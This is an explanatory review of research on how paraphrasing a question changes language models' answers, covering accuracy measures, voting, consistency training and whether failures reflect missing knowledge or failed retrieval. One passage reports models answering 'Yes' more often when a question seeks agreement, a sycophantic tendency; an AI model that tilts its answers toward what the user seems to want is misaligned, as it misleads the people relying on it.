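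Now suppose that the original wording was the only one that failed on question 2 and the only one that succeeded on question 3. The model's original accuracy is still 50%, since it gets questions 1 and 3 right. A majority vote gets questions 1 and 2 right, so its accuracy is also still 50%. But the mismatch rate is now 50%, because the vote corrects the answer to question 2 and makes the answer to question 3 wrong, which leaves the total number of right answers unchanged.

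### Thirteen models and four sets of questions

Faghih and colleagues found this cancelling on a large scale. They tested 13 models: four from OpenAI, two Llama models and seven Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They used questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). They met two of the requirements above by checking the meaning of the rewordings and accepting any correct phrasing. For the factual questions, four language models judged each reply as right, wrong or not attempted, and at least three had to agree. For the mathematics, the researchers treated equal numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. They did not repeat identical prompts to measure a noise floor, which matters most for the OpenAI models because those ran on the company's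 servers.

These are the results for GPT-4.1, the most accurate of the 13 on factual questions.

| | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 38.3% | 76.3% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Average accuracy | 37.4% | 73.7% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Best-case accuracy | 49.2% | 85.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Strict accuracy | 25.0% | 58.5% | 70.0% or 87.2% | 84.6% or 88.1% |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |

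Across all the models, average accuracy was usually within five points of original accuracy and never differed from it by more than 7.3 points. But the mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings produced conflicting results. The highest figures came from small Qwen models. GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results in 8% to 30% of sets, depending on the questions.

Qwen3-1.7B's results on TruthfulQA are the clearest example of gains and losses cancelling out in the accuracy score. Its accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote, but the mismatch rate was 23%. The flip rates imply that the model lost about 22 of its 65 right answers and gained about 22 others.

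The mismatch rate is easy to misread because it also counts changes between a wrong answer and no answer. On TruthfulQA, the 22 right answers lost and 22 gained account for only about half of Qwen3-1.7B's mismatches. On SimpleQA, the same model had a mismatch rate of 22%, but its accuracy was about 1%, and only about 1% of the questions changed to or from a right answer. Nearly all the other mismatches were between wrong answers and no answer. A user may well care whether a model guesses or admits that it doesn't know, but this is a different problem from losing a right answer.

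Another measure is how often two wordings drawn at random from the same set get different labels, which is closer to what happens when two people ask the same thing in their own words. For GPT-4.1, the labels differed about 14% of the time on SimpleQA, 10% on TruthfulQA, 8% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH-500.

All 13 models did worse on the reworded GSM8K problems, by 3.3 to 6.4 points on average. But human annotators disagreed with the automatic check of meaning on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they reviewed, so a good part of this decline could come from rewordings that changed the problem. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each rewording, human agreement rose to about 98%, and GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. The smallest Qwen model's rate rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Faulty rewordings may therefore explain about a third of GPT-4.1's small instability on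 these problems, but they don't explain the much larger instability of weak models.

A few of the figures conflict. The two values for strict accuracy in the table above come from different tables in the paper. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the gap between best-case and strict accuracy implies that at least 27% of sets had conflicting results, but the reported figure is 21%. The size of the instability is uncertain by several points, although all the tables show that individual answers change much more than the totals do.

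Bigger models were generally more consistent. Models that wrote a long chain of thought before answering were also more consistent on average, but the improvement depended on the questions. With a chain of thought, Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate fell from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA but rose from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA rate also rose for three of the other five Qwen3 models. Reasoning may help more when the model can work out the answer than when it has to recall an obscure fact.

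### Synonyms, grammar and requests for agreement

To separate the effect of vocabulary from that of grammar, Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on three sets of questions, first with synonyms and then with sentence structures changed, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and grammatical changes by 1.6. On SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage and is scored on how far its words overlap with the right answer, synonyms lowered the score by 3.4 points and grammatical changes by 2.7.

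Much of the difference on MMLU probably comes from how the researchers applied the synonym and grammatical changes. In the Maslow example, the synonym version changed the answer options, but the grammatical version did not. On SQuAD, where the researchers protected the answer from substitution, the two effects were nearly equal. The researchers also made grammatical changes only to the main clause of sentences that met certain conditions. Vocabulary may still matter more than grammar, but the MMLU results probably overstate the difference.

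Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Part of this correlation is a floor effect. A model that guesses among four options gets about 25%, and the two weakest models scored 25.7% and 13.3%, so their scores had little room to fall. Among the three Qwen3 models, which all scored well above chance, the smallest lost 9.7 points and the largest lost 9.4. On the other two sets of questions, larger models tended to lose less.

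Some rewordings signal which answer the user hopes for. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, tested yes/no questions and found that many models answered "Yes" more often when the question included an expression that sought agreement. "Austin is the capital of Texas, isn't it?" and "Is Austin the capital of Texas?" have the same correct answer, but a model that favours agreement will also tend to say "Yes" to "Houston is the capital of Texas, isn't it?" The models also did particularly badly when a word was replaced with its opposite. This normally reverses the correct answer, so a model that ignores the change can look consistent while getting one of the two versions wrong.

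Opinion questions have no right answer, so researchers count how often a model's answer changes. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 such questions, along with five human-checked rewordings of each, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that alignment and reasoning design matter more than size. Five models that differ in all these ways at once are too few to settle that, but the conclusion is compatible with the effect of reasoning on TruthfulQA.

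### Medical questions

A changed answer could do harm in medicine, but the evidence there is mixed. Kostić and colleagues included AMEGA, a set of 135 open-ended questions about 20 clinical cases, with 1,337 criteria for judging whether a reply follows medical guidelines. Synonyms lowered the average score by 1.25 points out of 50, and grammatical changes lowered it by 0.54. Fourteen of the 23 models showed no statistically significant change with synonyms, and 18 showed none with grammatical changes. These effects are much smaller than on MMLU, perhaps because the model writes a long reply and the judge awards points for many separate parts of it. The averages do not show whether rewording caused a serious change in any single case, such as a missing warning.

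In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the type of change, reporting that medical and general models usually coped with simple synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. In one example, the patient was a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from both the original text and a version with different vocabulary, but diagnosed fluid on the lungs when the sentence structure changed.

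The disagreement may be largely about definitions. Alkaeed's syntactic changes can include replacing a phrase with a related one, which Kostić and colleagues would count as a change of vocabulary. His synonym program can also change the meaning, as in one example where it replaces "auscultation" (listening to the sounds of the body) with "stethoscope". He tested older models such as GPT-3.5, so his study is weak evidence about current ones.

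### How much of the effect comes from scoring

The largest reported effect dates from 2023, when Sclar and colleagues found that trivial formatting changes could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points on multiple-choice and classification tasks, according to Faghih and colleagues. The changes included capitalization, spacing and the way a prompt numbers its options.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods have exaggerated how much rewording changes models' answers. Many multiple-choice tests don't let the model write an answer. Instead, they compare the probabilities the model gives each option letter as the next token and count the most likely letter as its answer. But a model that would have started its reply with "The correct answer is" gives every option letter a low probability, and the highest-ranked letter may have little to do with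 the answer it would have written. A small change to the prompt template can then turn a nearly perfect score into a nearly random one.

Hua and colleagues ran seven models with 12 templates each on six sets of questions and scored most of them in two ways. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they compared the probabilities of the options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they let the model write its answer and had another language model judge it, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. They also report a range of 17 points for the second method, but this must be a mistake, since 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to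 0.92.

A good automatic rule can score answers as well as a language model can. For MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies algebraic expressions and recognises equivalent answers, and the results were about as stable as with a language model judge. The problem is therefore rigid scoring rather than automatic scoring.

Their own human check, however, shows that part of the effect remains. People marked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 questions from each set, under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues treat this as proof that templates have minimal impact, but on the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. That share was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and only 12% on SimpleQA. The low SimpleQA figure may partly reflect consistently wrong answers, which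 count as agreement, since the model got only about 16% of SimpleQA right when Faghih and colleagues tested it.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Scoring can explain most of the huge swings in total accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and may explain much of the 76 points, though Hua and colleagues did not rescore that experiment. It doesn't explain why individual answers change, because one study had people mark the answers and the other accepted any correct phrasing. Hua and colleagues' templates changed only the instructions around a question, so their results are weaker evidence of what happens when a user rewords the question itself.

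### Models from 2026

The 2026 evidence on frontier models is more limited. Li and colleagues used paraphrase as a control while studying why models rescue a dog that is in no danger before a device that water is ruining. Three Qwen models often wrote principles such as "human safety takes priority" in their chains of thought. Removing these statements made the models choose the living subject 10 to 15 percentage points less often, but rewording them without changing their meaning made no reliable difference. However, Li and colleagues reworded the models' reasoning rather than the question, which is the only part a user can reword.

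The newest models in the rewording tests by Faghih and colleagues and Kostić and colleagues date from 2025. As of the end of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a similarly large test of factual questions on newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5. The trend with size suggests that these models are steadier than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol's low noise floor would make even a small effect of wording easy to detect. But Qwen3 models had more mismatches on SimpleQA when they reasoned, so the problem may not have gone away.

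### Voting and averaging over wordings

The simplest remedy is to ask the question in several wordings and take the most common answer. Faghih and colleagues compared this vote with the answer to the original wording across 52 combinations of model and question set. The vote was better in 8, equal in 5 and worse in 39. Most of the differences were small, but these results don't justify using at least five times the computing.

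Comparing voting with the original wording is a little unfair to voting, because the people who wrote the test questions presumably tried to make them clear, and some of the questions may be in the models' training data. An ordinary user's wording is more like a random one from the set, so average accuracy across the set is the better baseline. On GSM8K, voting beat average accuracy for all 13 models, by 2.0 to 5.1 points. For GPT-4.1, it raised accuracy from 89.7% to 93.6%. On SimpleQA, voting did worse than the average for 11 of the 13 models.

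One would expect these results from simple arithmetic. If a model has an independent 70% chance of getting each wording right, a majority vote over five wordings is right 84% of the time. If the chance is 30%, the vote is right only 16% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong.

Voting might do better in practice than these figures, because Faghih and colleagues counted votes for "right" and "wrong" on the factual questions, while a real system counts votes for particular answers. If five wordings of the Dallas question produce "Austin" twice and "Houston", "Dallas" and "Waco" once each, "wrong" wins three to two, but "Austin" is the most common answer.

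Prompt averaging combines the probabilities instead of the final answers. Suppose three wordings give "Austin" 45%, 45% and 95%, with the rest going to "Houston". Voting gives "Houston" by two to one, but averaging gives "Austin" with 62%. Averaging uses more information, since a narrow win counts for less than a clear one. It needs access to the probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, and it takes as much computing as voting. It also cannot remove a bias that all the wordings share. If the model favours option A, for example, the order of the options has to vary too. Faghih and colleagues measured the gain from voting but not from averaging.

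Choosing the best wording in advance and asking only once would take less computation. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write variations of a prompt but cannot tell which ones will work best. A developer could still find a good template by testing many on questions with known answers, but someone with a new question has no known answer to test against.

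A user can also reword a question to look for signs that an answer is wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 76% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. Its original answer was right about 84% of the time when its answers to all the wordings got the same label, and about 57% of the time when the labels conflicted. But the check can mislead when a model gets most questions wrong however they are worded, as GPT-4.1-mini did on SimpleQA. Its original answer there was right only about 12% of the time when the label never changed, compared with 16% overall. A user could learn a little more by comparing the answers themselves, since two wrong answers can differ, but agreement between wordings is still not good evidence that an answer is true.

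### Having the model reword the question first

Faghih and colleagues also had models write several paraphrases of a question and then answer it in the same reply, with the paraphrases in view. They report that this improved performance on part of SimpleQA for six of seven models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
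| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

The method modestly improved GPT-4.1, which gave 2.4 percentage points more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. For GPT-3.5 and Qwen3-8B, the main effect was more guessing. GPT-3.5's right answers rose by 3 points and its wrong answers by 29, so the share of its attempts that were right fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4o attempted fewer questions, and the share of its attempts that were right rose from 45% to 49%. The method is a poor choice for the weaker models if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. It takes less computation than voting because it adds some text to a single reply instead of repeating the whole question.

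### Training for consistency

A developer can also try to remove the problem during training. Kostić and colleagues suggest a penalty for giving different outputs to synonymous inputs, though they did not test one. In a common form, the training program minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\; p(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions, $x$ and $x'$ are two wordings of the same question, $D$ measures how far apart the model's two sets of probabilities are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference matters. When the two wordings produce the same probabilities, $D$ is zero.

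This penalty favors consistent answers, whether or not they are right. In the table of four questions, training might increase the right answers to question 2 from four to five and reduce those to question 3 from one to none. Strict accuracy would rise from 25% to 50%, and the model's answers would no longer change with the wording. But original and average accuracy would both still be 50%, and best-case accuracy would fall from 75% to 50%. A developer who reported only strict accuracy could present this as a large improvement, even though the model would be right no more often than before.

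Ordinary instruction tuning already works a little like consistency training. Hua and colleagues point out that widely used training collections, such as FLAN, present tasks in many different templates, which may be one reason the models they tested were steady across templates. However, Takayama and colleagues found that some of the tendencies behind inconsistent yes/no answers were present before instruction tuning, which did not fully remove them.

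Unlike voting, consistency training needs only one answer per question once it is done, but the developer must first build a large set of checked paraphrases. Any mistakes in that set teach the model to ignore real differences in meaning. A model that learned to give the same answer to "Is this drug safe in pregnancy?" and "Is this drug dangerous in pregnancy?" would be consistent, but some of its answers would be dangerous. The training data therefore also need pairs of questions that look almost the same but have opposite answers.

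## Whether a changed answer means missing knowledge or failed retrieval

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to every wording of a question, but a developer who wants that answer to be right also needs to know why the answers differed. Suppose a model answers "Austin" to "What is the capital of Texas?" but "Houston" to "Texas has which city as its capital?" The model may never have learned the fact, in which case "Austin" was a lucky guess. It may have learned the fact weakly, so that "Austin" leads only narrowly and a rewording can reverse the order. It may have learned the fact well but be unable to retrieve it when the question takes the second form. Or the second wording may have given the model different evidence about what the user wanted.

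| Explanation | What the answers should look like | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Right no more often than guessing would be, in any wording | Training on the fact |
| Learned weakly | A narrow lead or deficit for the right answer in every wording | More training on the fact, in any wording |
| Learned, but not retrievable through this request form | Nearly always right in some forms and nearly always wrong in others, across many facts | Practice with the failing form, even on other facts |
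| Different evidence about what the user wants | Changes that suit the wording and that people would also make | Saying explicitly what is wanted |

A single changed answer is consistent with all four explanations. Researchers can tell them apart only by testing many facts or by controlling what the model learned.

### Paraphrases and reversed questions

Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that models gave inconsistent answers when prompts asked for the same fact in different words (cited in Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, 2026). This counted against the idea that a language model works like a database, which returns the same stored value for every query about a fact.

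Berglund and colleagues (2023) described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails on questions that run from B to A. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The two questions have different answers, so they are not rewordings of each other, but they depend on the same fact.

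Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and concluded that they had learned facts in both directions, not just one, and had trouble only in producing the answer to a reversed question. Nearly all the models did worse when questions were reversed. GPT-5, for example, retrieved 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. But when the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were easier than the originals for nine of them and about as hard for the other four.

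Choosing from a list is a much easier test, however. Suppose a model gives Oasis a probability of 4%, three other bands on the list 1% each, and a band not on the list 10%. It will pick Oasis from the list but won't name it unaided. Choosing correctly from a list therefore shows that the model learned something about the reversed fact, but it may have learned it only weakly.

### An experiment with invented capitals

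Missing knowledge and failed retrieval are hard to tell apart using real facts, because outsiders rarely know how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, or in what words. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, avoided this problem by inventing 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages.

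In the first stage, one copy trained on 1,000 of the pairs as statements only, such as "The capital of A is B." The other copy trained on the same pairs in five forms: the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B."). Both copies trained on the same amount of text. In the second stage, both trained on identical text that gave each of the other 1,000 pairs about eleven times, always as a statement. Any difference in how well they retrieved these new capitals must therefore come from the first stage, which included none of them.

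Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of the new facts in eight request forms and repeated the whole experiment with eight random seeds. The table gives the average share of facts for which the model's continuation began with the right capital.

| Request form | Statement-only copy | Five-form copy |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
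| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

The result is clearest for the list form, with a dash and a colon, which neither copy had seen in either stage. When prompted with it, the statement-only copy never retrieved a capital, while the five-form copy did so 97.7% of the time.

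The statement-only copy had certainly learned the facts, since it could not have guessed invented capitals correctly 99.5% of the time. Weak learning doesn't explain its failure on the list form either, because it still scored zero there after Jang and colleagues trained it on the new facts for four times as long. On the statement form, they detected no difference between the two copies in the probability of the right answer or in its margin over the best wrong one.

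The five-form copy had learned a skill that did not depend on particular facts. When every capital in the earlier label-style training was wrong, a model still retrieved 63.9% of the new capitals through the list form. When the earlier training covered currencies instead of capitals, the figure was 90.0%.

The last few words of a request mattered most. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the statement-only copy's score from zero to 94.8%, while adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request made little difference. Jang and colleagues also tried sixteen forms whose endings matched the training sentence to varying degrees. The copy retrieved 2% of the capitals on average when one word at the end matched, and 97% when four did. Small changes could sharply lower its score, which was 89.1% with "The capital in X is" but 2.2% with "For X, the capital is". A few of the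 sixteen forms, such as "The chief city in X is", arguably change the meaning too, so they are weaker evidence about rewording.

### Replacing one hidden state

Jang and colleagues next looked for where retrieval failed inside the statement-only copy. They recorded the hidden state at the last position of "The capital of X is", after the fourth layer, substituted it for the corresponding state in "- Capital of X:", and let the model finish its computation. Retrieval through the list form rose from zero to 96.3%. The reverse swap cut retrieval through the statement form from 99.7% to 2.3%. Substituting random numbers of the same overall size did not restore retrieval, and neither did replacing the state at the country's name.

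The researchers tested whether the borrowed state already contained the answer. They borrowed states from requests about other countries, which could not contain the right capital, and still got 95.1%. States from requests about currencies worked almost as well, at 94.6%. The capital must therefore have come from elsewhere in the model, and the borrowed state only made it retrievable.

Part of the effect comes from the word "is". A state taken from "The weather today is", which mentions no country, restored 73.4% after the fourth layer. After the sixth layer, the same kind of state restored only 1.8%, while states from requests that named some country still restored 70% to 78%. The result after the fourth layer is therefore close to swapping the last word of the prompt, but the result after the sixth depends on more than that word.

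The researchers also pushed the model's internal state during training, moving the state before each capital towards those that other request forms produce, while keeping the training sentences the same. With no change at test time, the model retrieved 94.3% of the capitals through "The capital of X:", compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after random pushes of the same size. This suggests that what a model can retrieve later depends partly on its internal state when it learns a fact.

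These are small models, with at most about 1.5 billion weights, and they learned the facts through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The main result held in three other models. The statement-only copies of Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B retrieved 4.0% and 4.8% of capitals through the list form, while their five-form copies retrieved 99.7%. But the statement-only copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B retrieved 60.3%, probably because its original training included more requests of this kind.

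A chatbot has usually had instruction tuning on many kinds of request, so it should behave more like the five-form copy. It has also seen a fact such as that Austin is the capital of Texas in many different sentences, whereas the invented facts appeared in only one. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that model size, earlier training and instruction tuning may all change the effect. Their experiment shows that a model can hold a fact and completely fail to retrieve it when asked in a reasonable way, but not that this is usually why a chatbot's answer changes.

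### Facts a model can no longer answer

Later training can also make a fact harder to retrieve. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, one after another, on twenty invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After training that repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the final model answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly.

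O'Neill and colleagues then looked at 54 cases from the repeated training in which the model got every question about a fact wrong. The original training had raised the log probability of a sentence stating the fact, and a median of 69% of that gain remained. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The model seems to have retained traces of the old facts but produced newer ones instead.

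The traces may be too weak for the model to answer any question about the fact, in which case it would be weakly stored rather than intact but inaccessible. If training had raised the sentence's log probability by 10, for example, a gain of 6.9 would remain. The sentence would still be about 1,000 times as probable as before training, but about 22 times less probable than just after it. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts.

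### Real facts in frontier models

Calderon and colleagues tried to separate storage from retrieval using 2,150 real facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to just before the answer, then had it either continue the text or answer a question. The model passed a test if more than half of its gradable answers were right, and they counted a fact as stored if the model passed either test. They counted a fact as known only if the model passed four questions without the surrounding text, two in each direction.

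By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they failed to retrieve about a quarter to a third of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that retrieval is now the main obstacle to factual accuracy in the best models.

Part of this gap follows from the definitions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, it would pass at least one of the two storage tests on 99% of facts but all four knowledge questions on only 66%, even though no test was harder than another. The definitions also affect the gap between popular and rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited, but it retrieved 84.6% and 63.3% of the stored facts. A 96% chance of passing each test for popular facts and an 89% chance for rare ones would produce storage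 rates of 99.8% and 98.8% and retrieval rates of 85% and 63%. Results on questions about the same fact are not independent, so this arithmetic probably exaggerates the effect, but a modest difference in how well a model learned the facts could look like a large difference in retrieval.

The results with a chain of thought are better evidence. Models built to reason produced 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. These simple facts required no long deduction, so the reasoning probably helped the models find them. Some of the difference could still arise because facts that pass a storage test are easier to guess.

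Calderon and colleagues also compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions, and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. This suggests that frontier models depend less on the exact wording of their training text than the statement-only copy of Pythia did. Individual answers may still have changed, since Faghih and colleagues found that gains and losses from rewording largely cancel out in the average.

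### Different parts of a model for different tasks

Retrieval can also depend on the task. An open question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a true-or-false statement can all test whether a model knows the capital of France. Elhelo and colleagues investigated whether a model uses the same stored fact for all four.

They first followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies from throughout its training. If models used one store of knowledge for all tasks, a model that could already complete "The capital of France is" and was competent at multiple-choice questions should also correctly answer a multiple-choice question about France's capital. In 47.9% of 1,031 such comparisons, it answered incorrectly.

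Next, they searched four other models for components that supported one fact in one task. For each pairing of fact and task, they used a training procedure to choose a small set of neurons and attention heads. Switching off the set had to disrupt that answer while mostly preserving answers about the same fact in other tasks and other facts in the same task. In tests of OLMo-2-7B on countries' official languages, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own task by 29% to 89% and on everything else by no more than 8%. The researchers also removed the country's name from the prompt, which lowered accuracy. Copying in the set's activations from the intact prompt recovered at least 69% of that loss.

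This is good evidence that different weights support the same fact in different tasks. It is weaker evidence about rewording, because answering a true-or-false question requires a different operation from answering an open question. Elhelo and colleagues chose each set of components using some wordings of a task, and the set still worked on other wordings, so different wordings of the same task seem to share components. The search also rewarded sets that served only one task, so components that carry a fact from a common store to one kind of answer might pass the test as easily as components that store the fact. The researchers accept that their sets need not contain everything the model has stored about a fact.

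They also found that a chain of thought makes a model less dependent on task-specific components. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off these components reduced accuracy on direct answers about landmarks by 20% to 72%, but only by 12% to 30% when the model reasoned first. Reasoning apparently gave the model other ways to retrieve the same fact, which would help explain Calderon and colleagues' results.

### What one right answer in several tries proves

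If a model answers a question correctly in one wording out of five, it is tempting to say that it knew the answer all along. Best-case accuracy, which counts such a question as right, is often taken as a measure of hidden knowledge. But a guesser also gets five tries. If each try has an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.1)^5 = 1-0.59049 \approx 41\%.$$

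Guessing at random on each wording would give a best-case accuracy of 41% with ten equally plausible answers and 76% with four multiple-choice options. A real model tends to repeat its guesses across wordings, so its best-case accuracy from guessing alone would be lower.

GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA seem to reflect more than guesswork. In Faghih and colleagues' test, the gap between its strict and best-case accuracy means that it answered about 24% of the questions correctly under some wordings but not others. Its average accuracy implies that it got about half of the wordings right on those questions. A guesser with a 10% chance per try would get only about a quarter of five wordings right on questions it got right at least once. On the mixed questions, the right answer and a rival seem to have been closely matched. Weak learning would produce this pattern, and so would retrieval that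 depends on the wording.

Some older evidence for hidden knowledge is open to the same objection. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama3-8B's first choice was right on 17.2% of questions from one collection, but that the right answer was among its five most probable choices on 57.9%. The paper treats the difference as knowledge that ordinary tests miss. But if a question has ten plausible answers, five different random guesses will include the right one half the time.

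*Inside-Out* (2025) compares two ways of ranking answers, which is a stricter and fairer test than giving a model extra attempts. Under its definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses the model's internal state ranks answers more accurately than any method that uses only its outputs. Across three models, the internal method measured 40% more knowledge on average. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a score rising from 50% to 70%.

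Another safeguard is to measure how often a model is right about things it cannot have learned. Before O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3 their invented facts, it answered about 4% of the questions about them correctly. At that rate, five independent tries would produce at least one right answer on about 18% of questions, so a researcher should subtract roughly that share before attributing the remaining successes to knowledge.

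### Reworded and indirect exam questions

Many test questions are available online, so a model may have learned a question and its answer together without learning the underlying fact in a form it can use when the wording changes. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested this with 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version that described the main people or things instead of naming them. Six models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Accuracy fell most on law and ethics questions, by 19.8 points from the originals to the indirect versions.

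Reddy and Karmakar conclude that much of the models' performance came from familiarity with the original wording. That may be true, but an indirect reference, such as "the state containing Dallas" for "Texas", also adds a step, so the new question isn't strictly a rewording. A model could fail at that step without having memorised anything.

The experiment also has technical problems. With 100 questions, each model's score has a standard error of about five points, and Reddy and Karmakar did not repeat identical prompts to measure how much the answers vary without rewording. GPT-4o, one of the six models tested, also wrote the paraphrases, and it scored 8.9 points higher on them than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored only 29.2% on the originals. Guessing would score about 25%, so a fault in the test seems likely. The reported average on the originals is 61.5%, but the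 breakdown by subject gives 66.0%, which would make the fall 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

Their explanation also fits their data poorly. A web search flagged 13.8% of a separate sample of MMLU questions as available online with their answers. The rate was lowest, at 10.3%, in the humanities, the category that includes ethics, yet ethics tied for the largest fall in accuracy. The study gives some reason to suspect that models do better on familiar wording, but it can't show how much of their knowledge depends on that wording.

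### When a change of answer is reasonable

Wording carries information, so some sensitivity to it is sensible. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker chose to say instead of the alternatives. The Rational Speech Act framework, which *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the leading formal version of this idea, treats a listener as someone who works out which beliefs and goals would best explain the speaker's choice of words. In its simplest form this is Bayes' rule:

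$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{words}) \propto P(\text{words}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

Suppose half of the people who ask a chatbot about the capital of Texas want only its name, and the other half want some background. If 60% of the first group would type "Capital of Texas?" but only 15% of the second would, then someone who types it has an 80% chance of wanting only the name (0.60/(0.60 + 0.15)). A short reply is therefore reasonable, and a longer reply might suit a longer question. But the wording is not evidence about which city is the capital.

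The argument works best for judgements. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade text, and changed "Is the response understandable?" to "Is the response […] clear and easy to comprehend?" They count the two as the same question, but acknowledge that the longer version may suggest a stricter standard. It arguably also has a different meaning, because a reply can be understandable without being easy to understand. A model that answered "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second might have been following the instructions.

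People's answers depend on wording too. In a survey experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg found that more Americans thought the United States should not allow speeches against democracy than thought it should forbid them. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people can choose differently between the same options depending on whether the options are described as gains or losses. These results are about opinions and risky choices, where people may not have a settled answer. Someone who knows the capital of Texas can usually name it whether the question is in the active or passive voice.

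Subasic and colleagues gave ten paid annotators the same reworded instructions as the models. The annotators rated 650 items, with at least three people rating each. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. People scored 0.80. Models scored 0.89 when they received an identical prompt five times, but averaged 0.40 when the wording changed. The models' agreement was higher on tasks with a clearer standard. It was 0.69 for judging whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, compared with 0.26 for judging the overall quality of a conversation.

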